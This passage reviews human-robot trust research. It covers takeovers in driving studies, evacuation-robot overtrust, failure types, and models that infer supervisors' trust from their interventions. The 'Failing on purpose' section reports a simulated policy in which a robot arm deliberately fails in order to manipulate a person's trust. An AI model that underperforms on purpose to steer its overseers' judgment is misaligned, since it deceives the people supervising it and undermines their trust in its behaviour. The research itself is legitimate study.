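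Holland and colleagues measured reliance more directly, but the effect was small. Dependence rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the deteriorating one. The difference between the two trends was significant, but neither trend was significant by itself.

Dependence could also have changed without people noticing anything about the aid. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time without help, and the aid's errors are unrelated to theirs. They would be wrong in 30% of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in all of their disagreements with an aid that is always right. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers, so they would switch to the better aid's answer more often even if they had learned nothing from its record.

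Average trust can also stay stable while some people's trust rises and other people's falls. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) distinguishes three patterns in how people's trust changes with experience. One group, the "disbelievers", were the least likely to follow an aid blindly. A model using personal characteristics predicted with 70% accuracy which pattern a person would show.

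### Takeovers in simulated and real cars

Trust and behaviour agreed more closely in a driving simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues. Each of the 40 participants took three motorway drives of about 15 minutes in a car that kept to its lane and speed by itself. The first drive was in sunshine with highly reliable automation. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how the drive went.

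Drivers' average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 in the first drive to 3.8 in the second, while their average number of takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3. They also watched the car more, with the share of time they spent looking at the tablet falling from 42% to 27%.

These changes don't show that lower trust caused the takeovers. The weather, the stakes and the car's behaviour changed together, and each swerve gave drivers a new reason to take over. Someone who trusted the car equally in both drives might still have intervened more in the second. Everyone also did the drives in the same order. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would have worked against their findings, because trust usually grows as people use automation.

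In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust dropped by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. A longer period of good driving before the failure therefore did not protect trust, nor did it clearly make the loss worse.

Among drivers who had the early failures, trust had begun to recover ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising over the following ratings. These drivers watched the road more as soon as the failures began but soon went back to the tablet, and by the end they were monitoring no more than at the start. Monitoring seemed to return to normal faster than trust, although Ebinger and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether this difference was real.

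Trust may have changed more in the simulator because failures there, such as a car swerving into the next lane, were obvious. In the colour task, raising reliability by ten percentage points meant five more correct recommendations in a block of 50, and without feedback people often couldn't tell which ones were correct.

Trust also changed sharply in *The Development of Overtrust*, in which people took a simulated 28-day jungle trip while a robot fed their pet. Their average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10 over the first three weeks, then fell to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth. Large failures may therefore change trust quickly even when people hardly respond to gradual changes in reliability.

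Drivers can watch the road and still fail to act. In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues in 2018, participants drove with highly reliable automation for about half an hour before the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed an obstacle, which the automation did not avoid. Some drivers hit the obstacle although they were looking at it and had their hands on the wheel, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road, but neither these reminders nor instructions about the system's limits prevented all the crashes.

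These drivers had reason to expect a lot of the car, and they waited for it to respond when trouble appeared. The expectation account predicts that they would have stepped in at the first sign of trouble. Their behaviour fits better with the idea that a trusting supervisor needs stronger evidence before taking over. However, the experiments did not compare cars with good and bad records, so they can't show whether drivers would have acted sooner with a less reliable car.

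### What screen tasks leave out

In the colour task, people had to give an answer on every trial, but someone supervising a robot can do nothing and the robot will continue. People who are distracted or slow to decide therefore rely on the robot by default. An advice task doesn't capture this, because the aid can't act until a person accepts its recommendation.

Advice also arrives all at once, while a robot's movement develops over time. The colour task can show whether people accept a bad recommendation, but not at what point in a movement they lose patience. The milk plant ran continuously, but operators changed settings or control modes instead of interrupting a visible movement.

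Screen tasks may also exaggerate how much a machine's record matters. The researchers chose a colour ratio of 51 to 49 so that the correct answer would be hard to see, which left people with little besides the machine's record to judge its advice by. Someone supervising a robot can often see that it is making a mistake, so its record should matter less.

Finally, people can overrule a recommendation with a click, but taking hold of a robot arm takes effort and may feel dangerous. A robot's mistake can also injure someone. The driving experiments are closer to supervising a robot because people had to decide whether to take control of a moving machine. But a driver who takes over late has little time to recover, whereas a supervisor can often move a slow robot arm to the right place just before it finishes.

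## Experiments on how a robot's successes and failures change trust and control

Most experiments with robots have found that failures reduce trust, at least for a while. Findings on whether people then take control are much less consistent, and most of the experiments didn't let people do so. The main exception is a series of driving experiments by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University, in which people could take over from a moving robot.

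### Switching out of autonomous mode

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people take a real robot through a slalom course as quickly as possible while passing each gate on a particular side, avoiding obstacles and doing other tasks. In autonomous mode, the robot drove itself. In shared mode, the person drove and the robot gave some protection against collisions. The researchers programmed the robot to take wrong turns at certain points, so that its reliability dropped early, midway or late in the run. After each wrong turn, the person heard an audio message giving the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty.

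In this experiment, switching from autonomous to shared mode counted as an intervention, and people filled in a trust questionnaire after each run. Drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched modes.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues examined the same data more closely in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*. They counted 125 switches in the runs with an early drop, 181 with a midway drop and 94 with a late one. These totals seem to include switches in both directions, so they overstate how often people took over. Only 39 of the 400 switches were responses to a warning message. In the other cases, people may have seen trouble coming or wanted to hand control back to the robot after a difficult stretch.

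The evidence on timing is contradictory. In the original analysis, people took twice as long to switch out of autonomous mode when the robot's reliability dropped midway as when it dropped early. That fits the idea that people are slower to step in after a longer stretch of good driving. But when Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only at switches that followed a warning, the longest delays came with early drops. They concluded that people took longer to recognise a problem near the start. This second result is based on at most 39 switches, and people may have needed time to learn what the robot's normal driving looked like.

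Among people who switched after a warning, those who waited through more warnings before switching reported less trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures can't tell the robot's errors from their own, so they choose the easier way of driving. A simpler explanation is that people who use autonomous mode more also see more of its errors. They would then hear more warnings and trust the robot less, even if trust had no effect on their choice of mode. The researchers also made the task too demanding to finish in time without the robot's autonomy, so some people may have kept using a robot they distrusted.

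Desai and colleagues also found that people tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. By contrast, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) cites a meta-analysis of 11 articles in which a robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, a correlation of 0.34. The driving task may explain the difference, because a bad run could be the fault of either the person or the robot. Drops in reliability changed how people rated their own performance, so they may have blamed themselves for some of the robot's errors. If so, a robot's failures could lower both a supervisor's trust in the robot and their self-confidence, which would have opposite effects on the decision to take over.

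A second experiment, reported in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), measured trust while people were driving. It found that early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but questionnaires at the end of the run did not show this loss. The 2012 questionnaires could have missed the effect of early drops for the same reason. Trust also showed inertia, meaning that it lagged behind changes in the robot's performance.

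In the 2013 experiment, feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, but this change was independent of trust. For example, a supervisor might take over whenever the robot signals low confidence and hand control back afterwards, without trusting it any less. When a robot gives people information about itself, a change in how often they intervene is therefore weak evidence that their trust has changed.

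The project report for this research, on the grants database Grantome, lists a slightly different finding, that status feedback can improve trust but increases the operator's workload. The team also found that people trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation, perhaps because they noticed fewer of its errors. Such trust is poorly calibrated. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) proposed ways to measure how closely trust follows a robot's performance from moment to moment.

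### After a single failure

Robinette, Howard and Wagner studied whether people would accept a robot as a guide. They measured trust and use of the robot but not intervention, because nobody could take control of it. In two online experiments, people searched for the exit of a virtual office building. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, took a long detour on the way, or stopped in a corner with no exit. The analysis covered the 90 people in each experiment who accepted the robot in the first round.

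In the first experiment, people could earn a dollar per round, and the amount began to shrink after 30 seconds. Of those whose guide had done well, 80% said they trusted it in the second round and 83% used it again. Of those whose guide had failed, 40% said they trusted it, but 70% used it again. The difference in use was not statistically significant. Some people said they used the robot again because they were curious, expected it to do better next time, or thought a poor guide was better than none.

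In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time. This time, half of those whose guide had failed stopped using it, compared with 3% of those whose guide had done well. Reported trust was 55 percentage points lower after a failure than after a success. People therefore seem more likely to act on their distrust when they think a second failure would be serious, as the expected-value account predicts. But the robot in this experiment also looked different, with waving arms and emergency signs, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments.

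*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) used a similar simulation to test whether a robot could regain people's trust. The robot first led each person to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then went off, and the person could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or go another way. The researchers recorded which exit people chose and asked about trust, but again nobody could intervene. After a direct route, 71% followed the robot, compared with 24% after a roundabout one.

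An apology or a promise to do better had no significant effect when the robot made it on reaching the meeting room. When the robot made the same apology or promise during the emergency, people followed it about as often as a robot that had made no mistake. Telling people that the robot's exit was closer also worked, although the marked exit was about equally near. People had not forgotten the earlier messages, because the analysis excluded anyone who couldn't identify what the robot had told them. So the robot's record affected people's decisions, but new information at the moment of deciding could largely cancel that effect.

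### When people followed a robot that had erred

A physical version of this scenario gave a very different result. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a real robot lead people to a room, then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The experiment did not test whether people would stop the robot.

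According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's announcement *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the failing robot had entered the wrong room and gone round in circles. During the emergency, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway people had used to enter. The researchers suggested that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority figure.

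The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several less worrying explanations that the researchers considered. People may have realised that they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Many were young university students, who may trust technology more. These explanations matter because the online experiment had nearly the same sequence of events, yet most people in it abandoned a robot that had taken a roundabout route. A real robot, real smoke and researchers nearby could each have caused the different result.

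Only errors during the emergency made people doubt the robot. In a small follow-up, the robot directed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Gizmodo reports that two squeezed past the furniture, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six later said that they wouldn't trust the robot again, even though four of them had followed its directions or stayed with it.

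### Following a robot and leaving it alone

Robinette, Howard and Wagner describe an evacuee's decision as qualitatively different from an operator's, because an evacuee can't affect the robot and has to choose between its instructions and their own intuition. The evacuation results therefore aren't evidence that people won't interrupt a failing robot.

An evacuee also knows less about the task than someone watching a robot arm sort coloured shapes, because the evacuee can't see where the fire is and might reasonably think the robot can. The evacuation result fits the earlier suggestion that people give a robot the benefit of the doubt when they can't check its decision, but it doesn't show how people respond when they can check it.

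Ignoring a robot guide also takes a different kind of effort from correcting a robot arm. A person who ignores the guide has to find another way out, possibly with little time, while correcting the arm means reaching over and pushing it. But correcting the arm changes what it does and makes the person partly responsible for the result, whereas the guide is free to carry on when ignored. Some people might therefore refuse a robot's advice sooner than they would interfere with its work.

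### Which failures do the most damage

People may react differently to different kinds of failure, which a success rate doesn't distinguish. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a fair coin. They should have bet on the robot if they thought it was more likely to succeed than fail.

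The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). They compared three kinds of failure. A slip is a physical failure to carry out a correct plan, a lapse is a loss of the plan partway through, and a mistake is a wrong plan. The table shows the average change in score after a failure and after a video in which the robot failed but then succeeded.

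| What the robot did | Change after failure alone | Change after failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

People whose video showed only a success raised their score by 1.31. Slips and lapses hurt scores the most, perhaps because a robot that smoothly puts the wrong object in the bin has at least shown that it can pick things up. But the evidence that the types of failure differed is weak, because after correction for multiple tests the p-value was 0.068, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. The flask result is also hard to interpret, because 42% of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded.

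In the maze experiments, by contrast, it made no significant difference whether the robot took a detour or never reached the exit. Both failures had about the same consequences for people, since even the detour used up the time they had. People may distinguish between failures mainly when they learn something different from each about what the robot can do.

If people forgive mistakes more easily than slips, they could trust two equally reliable robots to different degrees. An arm that carries a shape smoothly to a hole of the wrong colour is making a mistake, so its failures might reduce trust less than a slip such as dropping the shape.

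Violette and colleagues did not measure intervention, and they did not measure trust directly. They point out that a person who could stop the robot might do so when it picked up the wrong object, and would then never see it recover. Their finding that people forgive a failure followed by a success may therefore apply less to supervisors who step in quickly.

### Repeated and varied failures

A robot with one persistent fault is easier to predict than one that fails in a new way each time. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested whether this difference affects trust. Fifty-four people each solved six puzzles with a robot, which placed four of the seven pieces in each. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Some people saw the same failure three times,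 and others saw each failure once.

Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures differed. For perceived intelligence, the difference was clearest at the second failure. People could attribute a repeated failure to a single cause, while three different failures suggested that the whole robot was unreliable. Ratings depended on earlier failures as well as the latest one. Robots that acknowledged a problem got higher ratings than those that carried on as if nothing had happened, especially after a planning or gripping failure.

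Participants sometimes had to correct the robot's errors themselves, but the study measured only their ratings of trust and perceived intelligence, not how often or when they intervened. A consistent fault could well affect trust and intervention differently. Someone who knows that a robot often fails to grip small pieces might trust it fairly well overall and still step in for every small piece.

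### How trust recovers

Trust can recover quickly if people keep seeing the robot succeed. After two successful videos, 95% of Violette and colleagues' participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower (3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else). This gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure, because the other group had by then seen three successes instead of two.

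*Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern with a physical robot. Twelve people drove it through mazes marked on the floor while it displayed recommended directions. It gave good advice in the first run, worse advice in the next two and good advice again in the last. Trust dipped and then recovered, and people ignored the advice more often in the middle runs, although neither change was statistically significant. Several people gave the robot a perfect trust rating in the first run, but nobody did in the last. The study didn't measure intervention, because people drove the robot themselves throughout.

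Trust may be harder to recover if the robot has raised expectations. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. In the same experiment, the first failure reduced trust the most. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found a contrast effect in how people adjust their trust, which suggests that the order of successes and failures matters as well as their number.

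In these experiments, people saw the robot's later successes whether or not they trusted it. But Desai and colleagues' drivers could switch to shared mode and see less of the robot's autonomous driving, so their trust may have had less chance to recover.

### Noticing that reliability has changed

People can respond to a change in a robot's reliability only if they notice it, or think they have. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) tested whether 20 students noticed such changes in virtual reality. The students watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, at four seconds per object, and pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable it was. The arm's reliability, which was 25%, 50% or 75%, then stayed the same or changed to another of those levels. The students indicated when they noticed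 a change, when they felt sure of the new level, and whether reliability had gone up or down. The experiment did not measure trust or intervention.

The students made their judgements before they had seen enough attempts to be confident, and they were poor at detecting changes. A lack of feedback can't explain the result, because the students could see whether each attempt had succeeded, unlike people in the colour task described earlier.

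Judging an arm's reliability takes more attempts than it might seem. Suppose an observer knows that an arm succeeds either 25% or 75% of the time, considers both equally likely and wants to be 95% sure which is true. They would need to see about six attempts on average. To tell 50% from 75%, they would need more than 20, which would take well over a minute at the speed of Furuya and colleagues' arm. An observer who doesn't know the possible success rates in advance would need even more attempts.

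Failures can also be hard to recognise. While choosing failures for their maze experiments, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped this and other failures that people were slow to recognise, so their results apply only to failures that people noticed fairly quickly.

A supervisor who judges a robot arm on its first three attempts would sometimes take over from an arm that usually succeeds and leave alone one that usually fails. An arm that succeeds 75% of the time will fail at least two of its first three attempts about 16% of the time, and an arm that succeeds 25% of the time is equally likely to succeed in at least two.

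## Models fitted to people's interventions

Most of the experiments so far compared averages, such as trust after a failure with trust after a success. Some researchers have instead fitted mathematical models to long sequences of attempts to predict whether a person will step in on the next one. These models treat trust as a quantity that a robot can't observe directly, though it can record the outcomes that change trust and the interventions that reveal it.

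Each model has two parts. An update rule describes how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention. A choice rule gives the probability that someone with a certain level of trust will leave the robot alone. Once researchers have estimated both, they can also use the choice rule to infer someone's trust from their behavior. If people with low trust intervene more often, an intervention is evidence of low trust.

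A program can therefore keep a running estimate of a supervisor's trust and use it to decide what the robot should do next. Such programs usually use a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a model for choosing actions when part of the situation, here the supervisor's trust, is hidden.

### Clearing a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people supervising a robot arm that cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. They fitted their model to data from 222 people who did the task online. For each object, people watched a video of the arm starting to move and chose whether to let it continue or to pick up the object themselves. A second video showed the result. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the task and after each object.

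The researchers told people in advance how many points each outcome was worth. The last row of the table gives the chance of success below which people should intervene, calculated with the expected-value rule described earlier.

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break-even chance of success | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

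The break-even chance of success is (0 + 9) / (3 + 9), or 0.75, for the glass and (0 + 4) / (2 + 4), or 0.67, for the can. Someone who wants points should never intervene on a bottle, because dropping one loses no points. Someone who thinks the arm has a 70% chance of succeeding with any object should therefore let it handle the bottles and the can but intervene on the glass.

In the update rule, a person's new trust is a multiple of their old trust plus a constant, with some random variation. The multiple and the constant depend on the object and on what happened to it. In the fitted model, trust rises after a success, especially if it was low, and falls after a failure, especially if it was high. After an intervention, trust stays the same or falls slightly, so the arm can't gain the trust of a person who keeps intervening.

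The choice rule first converts trust into a belief about the arm's chance of success with each object. It then calculates *v*, the average value of leaving the arm alone, and sets the probability that the person does so to 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)). If someone's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the probability that they leave the arm alone rises from 14% to 86% for the glass, but only from 65% to 71% for a bottle. Trust therefore matters most when a failure would be worst. The observed choices had a similar pattern. People usually let the arm try the bottles even when they didn't trust it much, and they intervened far less on the glass when their trust was at its maximum.

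The rule is only an approximation, because it has no parameter for how closely people follow the points. Under the rule, someone certain that the arm would succeed would still intervene on 27% of bottles and 5% of glasses. A person who cares about the consequences of a failure would intervene more often on glasses than on bottles.

### Leaving the glass until last

Chen and colleagues then used the model to choose the order in which the arm picked up the objects. The arm started with the bottles, then picked up the can and finally the glass. For comparison, another version of the arm did not take trust into account and started with the most valuable object, the glass, followed by the can and then the bottles. The arm always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary.

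In an online experiment with 201 people, those who saw the trust-based order intervened 54% less on the can and 31% less on the glass. The researchers repeated the comparison with a real robot arm and 20 people, who could press a button to stop it. Nobody who saw the trust-based order intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass were 71% lower. With ten people in each group, that must mean two people intervened on the glass instead of seven. Teams using the trust-based order also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

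These results are good evidence that people intervene less on a risky action after seeing a robot succeed at safer ones. The evidence that trust explains the change is weaker.

To test whether trust was needed, Chen and colleagues compared their model with one in which people's belief in the arm never changes. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data and is better when closer to zero, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. But the model with trust has at least three more adjustable numbers, because it uses two for each object instead of one. Under Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra number must improve the log-likelihood by at least 1 to justify including it. The improvement was 3.03, so the two models score almost equally. If the number that describes random variation in people's ratings also counts as an extra,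 the simpler model scores slightly better.

This rough calculation doesn't rule out an effect of trust. The same six numbers were used to describe everyone, although the researchers note that people varied a lot. A model that allowed for those differences might show a clearer effect of trust, or it might show that some people intervene more than others throughout.

People's trust ratings don't settle the question either. In the 2018 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between the two orders. They suggest that early successes count for more, so the arm that started with the glass gained a lot of trust from the people who let it continue. Trust could still have affected interventions. It rose during the task in both groups, so people whose arm left the glass until last probably trusted it more by the time it reached for the glass. In that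 case, the trust-based order moved the risky object to a point where trust was already high, without producing more trust overall.

People could also have learned from the arm's record without any change in their attitude towards it. Under the counting rule described earlier, someone who has seen nothing puts the arm's chance of success at 0.5, which is below the break-even point for the glass. After four successes they put it at 5/6, or 0.83, which is above that point, so they should take the glass if it comes first and leave it to the arm if it comes last. The experiment can't distinguish this learning from trust, because in the comparison model people learned nothing.

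### Failing on purpose

Under the same model, the best policy can be for a robot to reduce a person's trust. Chen and colleagues simulated an arm that would drop the glass 90% of the time. The team loses an average of 7.8 points if the person leaves the glass to this arm, so intervening is better. If the arm couldn't fail deliberately, the best policy was to start with the glass, because people trust the arm least at the beginning and are most likely to stop it then.

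The researchers then allowed the arm to fail on purpose and cut the reward for successfully moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Under the best policy, the arm now reached for the can first to test the simulated person's trust. If the person let it continue, their trust was probably high, and the arm deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass. If the person took the can, their trust was probably already low, so the arm didn't need to fail on purpose.

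Deliberately failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, while getting the person to take the glass instead of leaving it to the arm saves 7.8 points. Deliberate failure is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. If each bottle were worth a full point, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for a policy designed to maximise trust. The difference was statistically significant but small, and no real people took part. The simulation also ended after five objects. If a robot worked with someone for months, the lost trust would continue to affect their work together, and the person might trust it much less if they found out that it had failed deliberately.

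The policy also depends on treating trust as a single number, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. A person who saw the arm drop a plastic bottle might conclude only that it is bad with bottles. Warning the person about the glass would be simpler, but the robot arm couldn't speak. The researchers also argue that people may ignore warnings about a machine that has worked well for a long time, and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

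### Inferring trust from interruptions

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) fitted a model using only what people did, without their trust ratings. Participants supervised a simulated mobile robot that took objects off grocery shelves and put them in a bin. The robot succeeded 97% of the time on easy trials, where it had a clear path to the object, and 75% of the time on hard trials, where an obstacle blocked the direct path.

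People could let the robot try to collect the object, or interrupt it and collect the object themselves with a joystick. On some trials, the robot asked for help instead of trying, and the person took over. The team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded and 1 if it asked for help, got nothing if the person interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed. The researchers recruited 39 students and excluded six, mostly for not paying attention or not following instructions. The remaining 33 did 71 trials each.

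In this model, trust is either high or low. On easy trials, people almost always let the robot try, with a probability of 1 at high trust and 0.97 at low trust. On hard trials, the probability was 0.94 at high trust and 0.43 at low trust. The next table shows how likely trust was to change after each kind of trial.

| What happened | High trust became low | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trial, robot succeeded | 0% | 0% |
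| Easy trial, robot failed or person interrupted | 71% | 0% |
| Easy trial, robot asked for help | 0% | 0% |
| Hard trial, robot succeeded | 0% | 64% |
| Hard trial, robot failed or person interrupted | 33% | 12% |
| Hard trial, robot asked for help | 0% | 13% |

These numbers can be used to estimate one person's trust during a trial. The model gives an 82% chance that trust is high at the start. If the person lets the robot attempt a hard trial, that chance rises to 91% by Bayes' rule. It then rises to 97% if the robot succeeds or drops to 62% if it fails. If the person interrupts instead, the chance drops from 82% to 32%, before counting any effect of the interruption itself on trust. On an easy trial, letting the robot try leaves the estimate at 82%, because people do that whether or not they trust the robot. Interventions therefore reveal trust mainly when the task is risky enough for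 people to disagree about whether to step in.

The estimates at high trust are fairly precise, but those at low trust are not. The chance of relying on the robot at low trust has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 73%. The 64% chance that a hard success restores trust has a standard error of 27 points. The 13% chance that a request for help restores trust has a standard error of 17 points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Failures on easy trials were also rare, at about one per participant.

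The table combines failures and interruptions because Mangalindan and colleagues coded every interruption as a bad experience with the robot, reasoning that the person must have expected it to fail. On hard trials, people interrupted 18% of the robot's attempts, so there were probably about as many interruptions as failures that people saw. In the model, an interruption has the same effect as a failure, even if the robot was about to succeed, so the model can't show whether interrupting a robot by itself lowers trust.

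Survey answers give some support for calling the hidden quantity trust. Participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale each time the robot cleared a shelf. Those who gave higher ratings generally had a higher estimated chance of being in the high-trust state. But the estimates varied widely for people who gave middling ratings, and nobody chose any of the three lowest ratings. The survey is therefore least informative about low trust, where the model is also least certain.

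### When interrupting was worthwhile

Low trust may have made people interrupt too often in this experiment. On a hard trial, letting the robot try earned 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, while interrupting earned nothing. Someone who knew only that the trial was hard should never have interrupted. Letting the robot try was the better choice whenever its chance of success was above 4/7, or about 57%, which is well below the robot's actual 75%.

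Interrupting raised the expected score only when a person could see that a failure was coming. A warning sign had to be at least 2.25 times as common in failures as in successes to bring the robot's chance of success below 0.57. A supervisor who spotted every failure and never interrupted a success would have averaged 2.25 points on hard trials, so foresight could add up to one point per trial. However, Mangalindan and colleagues report that supervisors interrupted before the robot tried to collect the object, so the supervisors probably saw little of its movement before deciding.

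At low trust, people interrupted 57% of the robot's attempts on hard trials. If these interruptions were no better than guesses, each one lost 1.25 points on average. But the results don't include how many of the interrupted attempts would have failed, which is needed to calculate the rates of missed and unnecessary corrections. Some people who appeared to have low trust may simply have been good at noticing trouble.

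### Asking for help

A robot that expects an interruption can ask for help first. Mangalindan and colleagues used their model to work out when it should ask. The robot should never ask on easy trials. On hard trials, it should ask unless the estimated probability that the person has high trust exceeds about 73%.

Considering only the current trial gives nearly the same threshold as this policy, which the researchers describe partly as a way to rebuild trust. Attempting a hard trial is worth 1.25 points times the chance that the person lets the robot try, or 1.18 points at high trust and 0.54 at low trust. Asking for help is always worth 1 point, so attempting is better when the chance of high trust is above 0.73. In the model, the policy therefore helps mainly by avoiding interruptions, and any lasting effect on trust adds little.

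The researchers tested the policy on 18 new participants, who also worked with a robot that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 without it, a significant difference. People also reported more trust after working with the robot that asked for help, although the increase from before the experiment was just short of significant.

Chance probably contributed to the high score. With 20 easy and 20 hard trials, a robot that always tried and was never interrupted would score about 81 points on average. By the same estimates, a robot that asked for help on every hard trial, without estimating anybody's trust, would score about 76. The researchers didn't test such a robot, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from tracking trust and how much from asking for help more often.

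### Adding a second task

In a companion study, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise the same kind of robot while using a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. Eleven people did 60 trials each and rated their trust after each trial. They interrupted the robot 9.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% in an earlier version of the study without the ball task. The lower rate fits the idea that a second task leaves people with less attention for the robot, though the two groups were small and made up of different people.

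In the model of trust, a person's trust after each trial is 92% of its previous value plus an amount that depends on what happened. On hard trials, this amount is +0.78 for a success, −0.43 for a failure and +0.52 for a request for help. For an interruption, it is −0.12 on either kind of trial. On a hard trial, someone whose trust starts at 7 out of 10 rises to 7.2 after a success, falls to 6.0 after a failure and falls to 6.3 after interrupting.

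Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can increase trust, because the model's number for requests is positive. But in the model, a request on a hard trial raises trust only when trust starts below 6.5. A person at 7 stays at about 7.0, because the added 0.52 only makes up for the 8% of their trust that they lose. Asking for help seems to be much better for trust than failing, but not as good as succeeding.

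In the model, a robot's reliability also has a large effect on how much people eventually trust it. If the robot attempted every trial and nobody interrupted, average trust would settle at about 6.0 on hard trials, where the robot succeeded 75% of the time, and about 8.9 on easy trials, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

Trust has a smaller effect on intervention. The model predicts that someone with a trust rating of 7 who scores about 85% on the tracking task will interrupt 11% of the robot's attempts on hard trials. If their trust fell to 4, they would interrupt 18%. If their trust stayed at 7 but they engaged less with the tracking task, scoring only 50%, they would interrupt 33%. People's attention to the tracking task therefore seems to have mattered more than their trust in the robot. But these estimates are rough because they come from only 11 people, and people who were already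 worried about the robot may have neglected the tracking task for that reason.

Five new participants then tried a robot that used both trust and engagement to decide when to ask for help. They interrupted it 16 times in total, compared with 23 times for a robot that always attempted the task. This small difference may not reflect how people felt about the robot, because a robot that asks for help more often makes fewer attempts that people can interrupt.

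### How successes and failures add up

All of these models assume that a person's next level of trust depends on their current level and the latest outcome, not on the order of earlier outcomes. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. In the study with bottle-sorting videos described earlier, Violette and colleagues found that a success affected a robot's perceived reliability equally whether or not it came straight after a failure. But the experiment with the puzzle-solving robot produced evidence against the assumption.

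Chen and colleagues also found that, with the real arm, successes on the first two objects raised trust more than later ones did. When they added this to their model, the best policy was to move the can second instead of fourth, because an early success with a moderately risky object earned more trust.

The models also differ on how quickly trust recovers. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), which also treats trust as either high or low, estimates that a successful delivery changes low trust to high with a probability of 0.21. At that rate, recovery would take about five successes on average, compared with one or two successes on hard trials for the shelf-picking robot. When people with low trust chose to control the delivery robot manually, their trust always stayed low. This matches Lee and See's prediction that people who stop using a machine lose the chance to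 learn that it works.

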